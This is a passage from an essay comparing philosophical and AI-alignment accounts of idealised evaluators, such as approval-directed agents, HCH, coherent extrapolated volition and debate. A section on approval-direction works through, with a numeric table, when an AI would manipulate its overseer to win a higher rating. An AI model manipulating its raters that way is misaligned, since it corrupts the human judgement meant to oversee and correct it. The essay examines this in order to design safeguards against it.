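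He could press Sobel in the same way by asking why a desire that matches its object deserves authority that an ignorant desire lacks. Sobel's answer seems good enough to me for cases like the ice cream, where it is hard to see what else finding out what someone likes could mean. A demand that also rules out Hubin's theory leaves the constituting reading with almost no way to allow for people being mistaken about their own good, which suggests that the demand is too strict.

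But Sobel's defence justifies only part of the idealisation an AI evaluator would need. It justifies giving a rater the traffic survey, because without it she misunderstands what the council is choosing. It also justifies a day in a wheelchair on the high street, since Sobel counts what an experience is like among the facts. It doesn't justify Firth's requirement that the judge be disinterested. The shopkeeper may understand both briefs perfectly and still prefer the one that protects her shop, and her preference is fully "for" its object. Anyone who wants to exclude that preference needs another argument, probably a moral one about fairness.

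Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, has complained that both critics and defenders of idealisation overlook how different its roles can be. Two of these roles are correcting the shopkeeper's picture of the options and removing her partiality.

### Why you take the paint to the window

Hume noticed that we call the colour a healthy eye sees in daylight a thing's real colour, even if we think colour exists only in the senses. Jurjako (2024), in *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, uses a similar comparison to reply to Enoch.

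Two scientific facts cast doubt on the idea that colours belong to objects independently of anyone who sees them. Wavelengths of light lie along a line, while the hues we perceive form a circle, and different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly alike. These facts don't settle the matter, and some philosophers still argue that colours are objective properties. But it is at least a respectable view that an object is red because it tends to look red to people with normal vision in normal conditions.

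On that view, our responses constitute colour. Yet someone who sees a car under an orange street lamp still has an excellent reason to wait for daylight before deciding what colour it is, because the definition counts her response in those conditions. She would check colours the same way if she believed they were independent of perceivers.

Jurjako concludes that Enoch infers too much from the watch example. When we improve our way of finding something out, we assume that our present impression could be wrong, but we need not assume that the fact is independent of every possible impression. For example, whether a car is red can depend on how it looks in daylight without depending on how it looks tonight.

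He offers a parallel definition of reasons: a fact is a reason for someone to do something if, when rational, she would be disposed to do it on the basis of that fact. The man with the glass of petrol can be wrong about his reasons because they depend on how he would respond when rational, not on how he responds now. Jurjako also disputes Enoch's claim that ordinary people assume independent values, citing studies in which their views about the objectivity of moral claims varied by person and by issue.

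Critics have found several weak points in the comparison between values and colours. In *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, Jaffro objects that seeing a colour isn't much like appreciating a value, because a responsible person appreciates values in the light of many moral considerations. A rater choosing between two briefs is doing something closer to appreciating a value than to seeing a colour. Attila Tanyi worries that reasons may lose their authority if we decide that they depend on us, whereas very little changes if we decide the same about colours. *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?* (Sun, 2026) raises the related concern that the point of moral reasons may be to bind people whatever they happen to want.

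In his 2026 replies, Jurjako answers that morality would probably survive the discovery, since people who live together find shared rules very useful. He admits this is a hunch. He also says that rationality, as he understands it, doesn't guarantee that everyone will reach the same judgements.

The colour analogy seems to defeat the claim that a constituting view can never have a reason to idealise, but it helps much less with choosing the ideal conditions, which is a separate problem. Human colour vision is fairly uniform, and Jurjako suggests that daylight counts as normal because our ancestors needed to recognise food and mates by day. Nothing comparable picks out the normal conditions for judging a street plan. The judge might spend a week with the council's files or a year driving the local bus, and could reach a different view in each case.

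### Which reading fits the high street?

The detecting reading is the right one for the traffic count in brief A, because the survey's figure existed before anybody read the brief. Enoch's watch example explains why the idealised evaluator should have more time and a copy of the survey. It also explains why the council may not need her, since an ideal verdict on the count adds nothing once a clerk has compared the brief's number with the survey's.

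There is no single page the council can check the sales forecasts against, so it may have to rely more on a good judge. But she is still trying to get right something that doesn't depend on her approval.

How many marks brief A should lose for the wrong count is only partly a factual question. An evaluator might treat the error as fatal, because the whole case for closure rests on traffic, or as minor, because the plan would make sense at either figure. She can settle the factual part by checking whether the recommendation changes when the number does. The rest depends on how much a council should mind receiving a careless brief, even if the carelessness did no harm. A single score out of ten doesn't show how much of the deduction depends on each.

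The constituting reading is most appealing in the choice between faster buses and more parking outside the pharmacy. Many people doubt that there is an independent fact about exactly how many minutes saved on the bus would make up for one lost parking bay. If there isn't, the evaluator has nothing to detect, and her verdict could settle the matter only because the council has agreed to use it. Another group of judges with different values might then make a different brief the better one, and neither group would be mistaken.

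Someone who believes in independent moral facts can say that the judge's verdict only detects what is good in this case too. She may think that the town owes disabled residents access to the pharmacy, whatever any judge prefers, and that a good judge would recognise this. Her difficulty is showing that a given judge is reliable. We can check the judge's traffic count against the survey, but we can check the verdict on the parking bays only against other moral judgements, including our own.

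Hubin's more modest approach may be enough for part of the problem. If the councillors already agree that they want a safe street and busy shops, correct information helps them get what they actually want, and nobody needs to ask what idealised councillors would want. The approach doesn't help where their basic aims conflict.

Levinson's question then becomes harder to answer. A shopkeeper who doubts the idealised evaluator about traffic can check the number in the survey. But if the evaluator prefers brief A because quicker buses matter more than parking, she has no similar way to check that judgement. The council might tell her that she would agree if she knew what it was like to depend on the bus. If that is true, it gives her a reason of the kind Railton described, because the advice comes from a better-informed version of herself. If she would still disagree, the council is asking her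 to accept the preferences of a judge whom somebody else specified.

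## How have AI researchers specified the idealised evaluator?

AI researchers have been specifying idealised evaluators since at least 2004. Most of them wanted to give a very capable AI a goal without first writing down everything people value, rather than to grade documents. They defined that goal by what some person or group would conclude under better conditions. We can compare their proposals by asking who judges, under what conditions, on what question, and how the verdicts combine.

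### Hugh thinks it over

Christiano's approval-directed agent has the simplest specification. The agent, Arthur, takes whichever action it expects a human, Hugh, would rate highest after considering it "at length". Hugh is the only judge, so there are no verdicts to combine. In a more detailed version, Hugh understands the situation, has a few hours to think, and answers "how good is this action?" on a scale from 0 to 1.

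How Hugh uses the rating scale strongly affects what Arthur does. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh can prevent this by making his ratings reflect how much is at stake. Suppose he gives staying put 0.995 in either case, because a delay does very little harm. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur stays put. A rater who only names the better of two briefs likewise leaves out how much better it is.

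One critic pointed out that somebody must define what counts as considering an action "at length", and what Hugh is like when he starts. A defender replied that a model could learn from examples of considered ratings, and that a poor approximation would make Arthur less useful but not dangerous. But whoever collects the examples still has to decide how long the raters get to consider each action.

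Christiano preferred a short period. He thought a few hours at a desk under normal conditions would be unlikely to change Hugh's thinking in strange ways, but after a very long time Hugh might care less about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. The AI researcher Owain Evans, in *Predicting Slow Judgments*, gave five days as an example. His "slow judgment" also lets the rater run experiments and talk to experts.

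More time doesn't remove Hugh's limits. If Arthur plays chess, it will choose moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if Arthur could have found better ones. Christiano accepted this drawback and hoped to reduce it by gradually replacing Hugh with more capable overseers, each approved by the one before.

### When the action changes the judge

Suppose there is an argument that would change Hugh's values and make him approve of anything Arthur does. A critic asked Christiano why Arthur wouldn't simply show it to him. The answer depends on which Hugh gives the rating. These numbers are invented, but the four cases are Christiano's:

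| | Rating for doing nothing | Rating for manipulating Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is now | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hugh after the manipulation | 0.1 | 1.0 |

An AI that maximises the rating it will actually receive will manipulate Hugh, because the altered Hugh would rate it 1.0, whereas the present Hugh would rate it 0.9 if it did nothing.

Arthur instead estimates a probability *p* that Hugh has been altered and uses the same *p* for both actions. Doing nothing then has an expected rating of 0.9(1 − *p*) + 0.1*p*, and manipulating Hugh has 0.1(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p*. With these numbers, Arthur leaves Hugh alone as long as *p* is below about 47%. This protects Hugh only partially, because *p* depends on what Arthur expects itself to do. If Arthur came to believe that it would manipulate Hugh, that belief could raise *p* enough to make manipulation look like the better choice.

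Christiano's stronger proposal was to ask how Hugh would rate the action if it had not happened. Only the top row of the table then matters, and manipulation loses 0.9 to 0.1. He also wanted to limit Arthur to actions too small to contain a whole plan for taking control.

This works less well for grading documents. Hugh can judge a description of a manipulation that never takes place, but he can't properly grade a brief without reading it, and reading it may change him. He could rely on a colleague's summary, but the brief might have changed the colleague.

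### One brain and several centuries

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term indirect normativity for the strategy of specifying what is good by describing how to find out. Approval-direction is a modest version of that strategy. Christiano had already tried a much more ambitious version in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He thought it was the first precise specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't consider it an adequate way to control AI.

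The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the procedure in two steps. The first is to make a mathematical model of one human brain. The second is to specify an environment in which the modelled person can spend centuries thinking about what is good. The person eventually settles on a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is, and that function becomes the AI's goal. Nobody could carry out the full calculation, but it would have a definite answer, just as there is a definite number of primes below 2 to the power 2^100. The AI would have to estimate the answer.

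The post lists what this leaves open: whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. Even modelling the brain involves ethical decisions, such as whether to include hunger. The post's author is less charitable when hungry, which seems a good reason to leave it out, but knowing what hunger is like may also be part of why people care about others who go without food. A programmer has to choose, and centuries of reflection could magnify the effect of that choice.

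Another difference is that Hugh rated a single action, while the modelled person decides how good every possible outcome would be. If the council used such a function, it would grade each brief by its results.

### A person who can consult himself

Christiano's next approach, in *Implementing our considered judgment*, avoids simulating centuries of thought. It defines a person's considered judgement on a question as whatever he would conclude after spending a few days on it with all the usual tools and an oracle. The oracle instantly gives his considered judgement, defined in the same way, on any other question.

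The definition refers to itself, but it is still precise. Let *J* be the oracle, and let *T*(*J*) be the answers the person would give after a few days' thought with *J* available. Then *J* reflects his considered judgement if

*J* = *T*(*J*)

In other words, thinking further with the oracle's help would not change any of the oracle's answers. Christiano calls this condition reflective equilibrium, philosophers' term for a state in which a person's judgements and principles fit together and no longer need adjusting. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one such *J* exists if the oracle may choose some of its answers at random.

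Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) named a closely related scheme HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In it, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so he is in effect consulting copies of himself, who can consult further copies. Christiano called it the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he thought it had plenty of problems. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI researcher Beth Barnes described it as one way to pin down what a person would answer if they "thought more and had more resources".

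Here is how Hugh might use it to compare the two high-street briefs:

- **Which brief would serve the council better?**
  - Are the main facts in the briefs right?
    - What is the daily traffic in the council's survey? *16,000 vehicles, but brief A has 6,000.*
    - Does the plan in brief A still make sense at 16,000? *Yes.*
  - Whom would each plan help or harm?
    - What would happen to bus users? *Plan A gives them a faster journey all day.*
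    - What would happen to people who must park near the door? *Plan B gives them a few bays, and plan A gives them none.*
  - How much should a faster bus count against a parking bay? *Hugh's own opinion.*

The four copies at the bottom answer their questions directly. Two copies in the middle combine those answers, a third gives an opinion on the weights, and Hugh, at the top, puts everything together. No copy has to consider the whole problem, and the one who opens the survey doesn't need to know anything about buses.

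But every copy is Hugh, so if he dislikes cars, the copy who compares buses with parking dislikes them too. Hugh could ask what a shopkeeper would think, but even a million more copies could only give him his own guess. HCH can greatly increase the amount of thinking behind a verdict while still using only one person's values.

The tree has to end somewhere, because if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, he creates an endless chain of copies and no one answers anything. One reader of Christiano's post suggested that Hugh should answer any question he can and split the rest into simpler ones. This can be powerful. To find out whether White can force a win in chess, for example, Hugh asks his copies about the position after each possible move. They do the same, and the copies who reach checkmate report the result. If Hugh handles draws and repeated positions carefully, the final answer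 is perfect, even though no copy has looked more than one move ahead.

If questions can lead back to themselves, even a complete description of Hugh may not determine the answer. If every copy of Hugh repeats the answer he gets from the machine about the briefs, then "brief A" and "brief B" are both consistent answers. Worse, an answer could be so persuasive that whoever reads it repeats it in reply to every other question. Christiano agreed that HCH can have several solutions in such cases and that somebody would have to rule out the bad ones.

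It is also unclear how much a tree of short thinkers can achieve. When asked about a tree of ten levels, in which each copy gets one day and ten questions, Christiano guessed that it could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity" if one technical addition were made to the scheme. He added that most people were less optimistic. Counting Hugh as the first level, this tree would contain about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. But one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus, as another reader objected, and no copy gets a second day. Each copy of Hugh starts as the same person and has to rely on what the others pass to him, so he can't build on his own earlier learning as one person thinking for three million years could.

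Hugh also has to be capable enough to use the scheme well. Christiano thought that a four-year-old with the same oracle would still have poor views on political economy, because the child wouldn't know what to ask. He hoped that adults are past a threshold where they can make up for their other limitations by asking "how should I approach this question?", but he had no proof. The oracle also doesn't supply missing evidence. Hugh can't work out Mars's exact weight by reflection, and his copies can't correct the traffic count unless someone gives them the survey.

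### What everyone would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together.

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew more, he would ask for box B. He might also plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with an extra week to think, he would find a way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Knowing more corrects his beliefs and thinking longer improves his planning, but neither changes his aims.

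Becoming more the person he wishes he were, however, would change what Fred cares about. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to be free of it. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the plan out of what Fred "would want". This change relies on Fred's own wishes about himself, whereas Firth's ideal observer has to be disinterested whether or not she wants to be. Under CEV, the shopkeeper would lose her partiality towards her own shop only if she wished to be less partial.

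The last condition brings in other people. People normally develop by talking to one another, so Yudkowsky didn't want to extrapolate the person Fred would become if he made every decision alone in a padded cell. Hugh's copies are much closer to that kind of isolation, because they talk only to Hugh.

Yudkowsky proposed measuring how far an extrapolation had gone by how hard its conclusion would be to explain to the actual person. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone told him the diamond was in it. Other conclusions might take him years of education to accept, and he might never understand some of them. The further the extrapolation went, the less Yudkowsky trusted it to recommend a specific action, though he was readier to trust it as a warning. For example, he thought that if our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons we can't understand,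 that might be a good reason not to destroy cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill our lives with them.

The wishes combine by strength as well as by number, though Yudkowsky gave no formula. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%, and blocking something should take less agreement than bringing it about. Later in the same essay, he demoted these rules to guesses about a good future because he didn't want to make his initial method too hard for people to replace. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI was to stop safely instead of guessing.

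Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives weight to everyone now alive, even young children and people who have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals and the dead, on the ground that the living can decide on reflection to include them. A commenter replied that there are many other plausible ways to assign weight, such as including everyone who has ever lived, and that none is an obvious one to agree on.

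Where people's considered wishes conflict, the AI should generally leave the matter alone. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want the AI to protect them from being turned into paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings. An evaluator built this way would probably mark brief A down for its traffic count, since hardly anyone wants a council to rely on a false number. It might well have no verdict on buses and parking. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid imposing a choice on people, but the council would still have to choose a brief.

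In *Alignment*, Oleg Trott proposes a version with only one judge. He instructs an AI to do what a chosen person, "having considered this carefully for a while", would have wanted, and he specifies the person as they were before the AI became superhuman. This helps with the problem of the corrupted rater, because the AI can't improve its score by manipulating a past version of that person. But "for a while" is no more exact than "at length". One reply to Trott collects objections to CEV, including Richard Ngo's point that there is no canonical way to make a person more intelligent or better informed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith goes further and argues that our hypothetical selves have only as much authority as we choose to give them.

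### The judge in a debate

Another approach uses an ordinary human judge and gives her better help. In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which of them argued better. Suppose one system defends brief A and the other points to the page of the survey that contradicts its traffic count. The judge can open that page and confirm the error in a minute, though finding it herself might have taken a week. Proponents hope a short debate will lead her to the verdict she would otherwise have reached only after much longer study.

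That hope requires some account of which verdict is the right one. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, define human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". They appeal to reflective equilibrium, as Christiano did, so the judge's quick decision is supposed to approximate one that further thought would leave unchanged. But the word "suitably" leaves the conditions for that correction open. Their definition also takes account of differences between groups of people, but it doesn't specify how to combine their verdicts.

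Irving and Askell treat much of this as a matter for experiment. They proposed having people play the AI debaters, so that social scientists could study how human judges reason without waiting for AI systems good enough to take part. Such an experiment could show that judges miss a wrong traffic count when a confident debater defends it, but not how much they should care about parking.

The judge may also answer a different question from the one she was asked. The researcher Joe Collman argued that if she cares above all about doing good, she might side with a debater who offers valuable information on another subject. For example, a conscientious judge asked about the high street might vote for the AI that revealed a dangerous fault in the town's swimming pool. Her vote could do the town a lot of good but be useless as a grade for either brief.

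### Versions for present-day systems

Researchers at Google DeepMind who study human oversight have given a more practical account of when to trust people's judgements. They wrote that people are "definitionally" more accurate than AI about human values. When a critic disagreed, they explained that they meant only that people are the source of human values, so an AI's action isn't in line with those values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions. They treat whether people judge accurately in a particular setting as an empirical matter, which depends on factors such as time pressure, expertise and how researchers ask the question.

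This combines the two readings of an ideal verdict. Human endorsement under the best conditions is part of what makes an action acceptable, while an ordinary rating is only evidence of that endorsement. But the definition excludes only actions that nobody would endorse. Each high-street brief would get the endorsement of some well-informed people, so both would pass.

The DeepMind researchers described how people might get closer to those conditions when writing principles for an AI to follow. Carefully selected and trained people would discuss a series of questions. An AI would then turn their answers into a draft and show how the draft would apply in different situations. The people would criticise the draft, and the AI could challenge criticisms that contradicted their earlier answers. This procedure is much more definite than "at length", though the researchers didn't specify who would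 select the people or what would happen if they never agreed.

The critic doubted that making people "more accurate" was the right aim. He argued that people are inconsistent even in calm conditions, and that their conclusions can depend on what they have read or how somebody framed an argument. He also suggested that snap judgements might be an important part of being human. He preferred to look for an account of human values that could allow for inconsistency and disagreement. He added that a good enough AI could predict what a committee would decide, so the committee would not need to meet. The researchers replied by asking how anyone would know that the prediction was right without consulting people. Their point seems stronger, at least until somebody has compared many such predictions with the decisions of real committees.

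Developers also ask models to imagine an exemplary person doing the task rather than grading it. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models suggests asking what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in Claude's position. The model has to supply the professional's opinions itself, so two models could follow the same advice and imagine professionals who would write different briefs.

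| Specification | Who judges | Conditions | Question | How verdicts combine | Main thing left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agent | One overseer, Hugh | Thinks "at length", perhaps a few hours | How good is this action? | One judge; the AI averages over its uncertainty about his rating | What "at length" means, and who Hugh is |
| Formal indirect normativity | A model of one human brain | Centuries in a simulated environment | How good is each possible outcome? | One judge | Whose brain, at what age, where and for how long |
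| HCH | One person and copies of that person | A limited time each, with further copies to consult | Any question put to the first person | Each copy merges the answers from the copies below | Which person, how long each copy gets, and which solution counts if there are several |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone now alive | More knowledge, thought, self-command and shared development | What should the AI do? | By strength and breadth of agreement; little or no action where wishes conflict | The exact weights, and how to extrapolate a person |
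| Debate | A human judge | Two AIs argue for different answers | Which debater argued better? | Usually one judge | Which judge, and what counts as suitable reflection |
| DeepMind researchers' drafting process | Selected and trained people | Discussion, with an AI that drafts and challenges | Are these principles acceptable? | Discussion and revision | Who selects the people, and what happens if they still disagree |
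| Anthropic's imagined professional | An exemplary professional, as the model imagines one | The model's own position | What would this person do? | One imagined person | Whose idea of an exemplary professional the model uses |

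## Would unlimited time and information lead to a single verdict?

If every reasonable judge eventually gave each brief the same mark, several of the choices that divide these proposals would no longer matter. The council could idealise a bus driver or a shopkeeper, start her on the traffic survey or behind the pharmacy counter, and get the same answer. In symbols, *V*(*r*, *I*, *q*, *x*) would be the same for every person *r* and every sensible version of the conditions *I*, so the aggregation rule *A* would only have to return that shared verdict.

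Even with unlimited time and information, different people might reach different verdicts. The same person might also reach different verdicts depending on the course her reasoning took, in which case the standard would have no definite answer even for a single judge.

### Where one person's thinking might lead

Joe Carlsmith has examined this second possibility in detail. His best guess had been a version of the constituting reading on which a person's own idealised values determine what is valuable for her, but he worries that nobody can say which process of idealisation to use.

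People's beliefs, habits and desires are tangled together, and the idealisation is supposed to turn them into a consistent set of values. On this view, the result determines what the person's values are, so nobody can test an idealisation by checking whether it preserved them. The problem would be easy for a simple robot whose goal, unlike a person's, is written into its program. If the goal were to make paperclips, an engineer could make the robot cleverer and then check that the goal was still there.

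A mind with full information would be nothing like a well-read human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines, and it can explain the appeal only by hesitantly comparing it to happiness. Carlsmith would rather create a field of happy puppies, but the giant warns him that this would be a dreadful mistake. It is unclear whether the giant sees something precious that he misses or simply no longer shares his values. Carlsmith adds that we could also imagine expanding an ant into a vast intellect, and few people would treat the result's opinions as a guide to what the ant had valued.

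An evaluator of street plans would need to know only the relevant facts. But somebody would have to decide which facts are relevant, and a narrow list could leave out one that would have changed her mind.

The order in which the judge learns things might also affect her verdict. People pick up many of their values by accident, from a partner's favourite books or a new group of friends. Suppose she spends her first year driving a bus down the high street. She may come to see parked cars as obstacles, and read the pharmacy customers' letters with that in mind. If she had started in the pharmacy, she might have read the letters first and then thought of the bus timetable as a minor convenience. She would end up with the same facts in either case, but she might view them differently.

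The philosopher David Velleman raised a related difficulty in 1988. Nobody is capable of knowing everything, so we would have to alter a person's psychology before she could. Many different alterations would work, and they might leave her wanting different things.

Some of what the evaluator read might also change her without teaching her anything. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now considers the book a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would say it had opened her eyes. An evaluator who reads everything will read that novel, so whoever specifies the evaluator has to decide whether she should read everything.

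One possible test for brainwashing is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever the message was. If a speaker can convince an audience of anything, his success is no evidence that he has shown them something. But people also become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and hardly anyone calls that brainwashing. The test would also miss a message that is a trap but works only because of its particular content.

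### Choosing how to idealise

Perhaps one idealisation is right for everybody, whatever they think of it. Carlsmith considers full information the best candidate. If there are no independent facts about value, someone who knows every other fact has nothing left to learn, so she has no reason to delay her decision.

A fully informed judge still has to make the decision. If a partly informed judge can't work out from the facts how many minutes on the bus are worth one parking bay, having more facts doesn't remove the difficulty. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes a fully informed person who converts to a religion. His information permits the conversion but doesn't require it, so another version of him could know just as much, reason just as well and not convert.

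Adding a method of reflection raises the same question. To reach reflective equilibrium, for example, a person has to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. Scientists can choose a balance by seeing which one makes accurate predictions, and she could use theirs. Carlsmith asks why she should, when on this view there is nothing in ethics for a prediction to match. Imagining a thousand copies of her debating and voting doesn't help either, because someone has to choose the voting rules.

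The person herself could choose how to reflect instead. Yudkowsky's proposal does this in part, since it extrapolates people towards who they wish to be. But she may be torn about that choice, just as she is torn about buses and parking. She may also give different answers depending on her mood or the last book she read.

Even if an evaluator has a settled opinion about how to reflect, it isn't obvious why that opinion should overrule her others. Carlsmith describes a woman who wants a co-worker to fail and also wishes she didn't want this. Idealisers usually side with the second wish, but both are only wishes. Another problem is that if whatever method an evaluator chooses counts as correct, she can't choose badly, yet she might pick one that ends all inquiry next Tuesday and leaves her with a false belief for good. If her chosen method led to the conclusion that she should give up something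 she loves, she might sensibly decide that the method was at fault.

The natural reply, that she wouldn't choose a bad method if she were wiser, appeals to her idealised opinions about idealisation, which is circular unless we already know what "wiser" means. We could require only that people who have undergone a method approve of it, but that test is far too easy to pass. If a procedure *P* made the shopkeeper care only about fast buses, she would probably call it a good way to reflect, because it led her to what she now considers the right values. A procedure *Q* that made her champion free parking would pass the test for the same reason. Brainwashing could also pass if it taught her to approve of brainwashing.

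Christiano's condition *J* = *T*(*J*) has a similar weakness, since more than one set of answers may satisfy it.

Any fixed stopping point also seems arbitrary. Suppose we define the verdict as what ten copies of the shopkeeper would conclude in a thousand years, with another ten copies spending a thousand years checking each step. We could just as well have chosen a hundred copies, a billion years, or a third team to check the second. A real council stops because the meeting has to end, but an ideal evaluation has no limits on time or resources that could explain where it stops.

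We might avoid choosing a date by looking for the point at which the judge stops changing her mind. If her verdict never changes after some year, it doesn't matter how much later we ask her. But nothing guarantees that such a year exists. She might alternate between the two briefs forever, and even a century without a change wouldn't rule out a later one. Two procedures could also settle permanently on different briefs.

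This is why Carlsmith treats his hypothetical selves only as advisers, whom he may follow or ignore. Some people would rather bet on convergence. They reason that if careful reflection leads everyone to the same conclusion, they gain by deferring to it, and if it doesn't, no outcome is better than another, so they lose nothing. One of Carlsmith's readers objected that this holds only for people who start with few convictions. A person who already cares deeply about something could lose it by following a process whose outcome depended partly on chance.

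### Could one mind compare everything?

So far we have assumed that the judge has all the information but is unsure what to conclude from it. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that the full-information theory of a person's good is unworkable because nobody could have all the information in the required form.

The argument's premises are that some ways of living can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one can make a person unable to experience another without bias. In his later article, Sobel recalls the example of a judge who has to compare all the first kisses she might have had. She could not experience the second as a first kiss, because she would already have kissed someone.

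She might forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, which examines whether the objections also affect Yudkowsky's proposal, describes two problems Sobel found with this. Suddenly remembering a life from a new point of view may be very different from living it, so she might still misjudge it. The process might also drive her insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for that person would go insane.

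Sobel also objected that a person's outlook changes with age, so idealising her at 20 and at 50 may produce two advisers who disagree, and choosing between them looks arbitrary. He added that an adviser who has known near-perfect lives might see the actual person's life as we might see our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

The philosopher Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995. Choosing a way of life can change what you like, whereas choosing peach ice cream over liquorice doesn't, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Rosati compares a life of sympathetic attention to other people with a life of determined obtuseness. To appreciate either one fully, you must already be a certain sort of person. A judge who could appreciate both would have to change her character to suit each life, and might have no character of her own left on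 which to base a preference.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such a judge is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He adds that the argument affects only theories that require a person to know everything about her options. If a theory required her to know only what she can know, Rosati might accept it.

Even then, her preferences might change. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who, if she married, would adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find her own marriage wanting, and prefer to be single. If she stayed single, she would have more relaxed standards and would prefer to be married. She could know all of this in advance and still not know which set of preferences she should go by.

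A smaller version of the problem remains in grading a council brief, even though no one has to compare whole lives. A rater who has read a detective story can't read it again without knowing the ending. Similarly, an evaluator who knows everything about the high street can't be confused by a badly explained paragraph as a councillor would be, so she would have to predict the councillor's confusion.

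That may be good enough. *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of replies to Sobel, reports that the philosopher Anton Tupa thought a judge could assess a life from facts about it without adopting the point of view of the person living it. It also describes a reply by Stephen Campbell, in which the judge compares lives two at a time and adds up points, accepting that the ranking won't be perfectly precise. People also rely on imprecise comparisons to make ordinary choices, such as which flavour of ice cream to have.

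Campbell expected different idealised judges to agree, largely because he asked them only which life would feel more satisfying from the inside. He took the answer to be a fact about the life, which any judge who had experienced it could report. He didn't expect the judges to want the same life for the person. If the most satisfying life were a serial killer's, most of them would presumably hope she chose another. A council could likewise get closer agreement by asking which brief the councillors would understand faster, but that is a different question from which brief is better.

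*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests using a parliament to handle disagreement within one person. A computer would simulate many versions of her, starting from different ages and developing along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade with one another. No member would need to live every life, so amnesia would be unnecessary. But the result depends on which versions are selected. If most of the possible versions went mad, for example, a random selection would consist mostly of mad ones. The parliament also means that a standard with only one rater may still need an aggregation rule, because the simulated versions of that rater can disagree.

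In 2009 Sobel still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible available, despite the serious criticisms that remained.

### A judge for the judge

Adam Smith's impartial spectator avoids some of these problems because he is only a well-informed human being with no stake in the matter. But since he is human, we might want to check that he is a good standard before relying on him. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* discusses a dilemma that the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord found in any such check.

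In Smith's theory, we approve of someone's reaction when we imagine ourselves in her situation and find that we would react the same way. A spectator who applies this test to himself can't fail, because he is comparing his reaction with itself. He might fail if a second spectator judged him, but then we have to explain why the second should judge the first without replacing him.

Sayre-McCord proposed asking instead whether the spectator would approve of *our* using him as the standard. He might not, for example if he noticed that people who try to guess his opinions usually guess in their own favour. Ben-Moshe thinks this only postpones the problem, because the spectator must use some standard to answer. If the spectator uses his own, Ben-Moshe sees no conceivable reason for him to say no. That seems too strong, given the example, but the spectator would still be relying on his own view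 of how much those biased guesses matter.

Ben-Moshe's solution is to have actual people check the spectator by asking whether they could recognise him as the best version of their own moral selves. Smith's spectator passes, since most people could come close to his position by learning the facts and imagining other people's lives. Firth's omniscient observer fails because no human being can identify with him.

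Someone could then demand a standard for that test, then a standard for that standard, and so on. Ben-Moshe replies that the test is for deciding whether we should use the spectator, not whether each of the spectator's verdicts is correct. He also borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that when a person identifies with something wholeheartedly, her commitment carries through to every higher level at which she might question it. He doubts that any standard beyond our own ideal selves would make sense to us or move us.

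This ends the regress by appealing to human psychology, so it may not satisfy someone who wanted a proof. It does give the council a reason to prefer a modestly idealised judge, such as one who has spent a month with the files and talked with everyone affected. The councillors could see themselves in that judge, but they would have no idea what to make of a mind the size of a galaxy.

It also makes complete agreement less likely, because different people can recognise themselves in different spectators. Smith noticed that manners considered very polite in Russia would seem rude at the French court, and he thought each country's manners usually suited its situation. On Ben-Moshe's account, people's ideal selves may keep many such local standards, but a universal spectator limits what those standards can permit. He counts the interests of everyone affected, so he rules out slavery even where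 it is customary.

Ben-Moshe's example of how a person might get there is John Newton, an eighteenth-century slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. Newton had lived among Africans, and he argued that people who excused the trade were misinformed about them. He also asked his readers to imagine the captives' terror. Ben-Moshe acknowledges that Newton's religious conversion may explain part of the change. Information and sympathy can lead someone to views far from those his society accepts, but one man's life doesn't show that they would lead everyone to the same verdict. The universal spectator's verdict on slavery also follows partly from Ben-Moshe's definition, since a judge who didn't count everyone's interests wouldn't qualify as a universal spectator.

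### What happens when people talk it over
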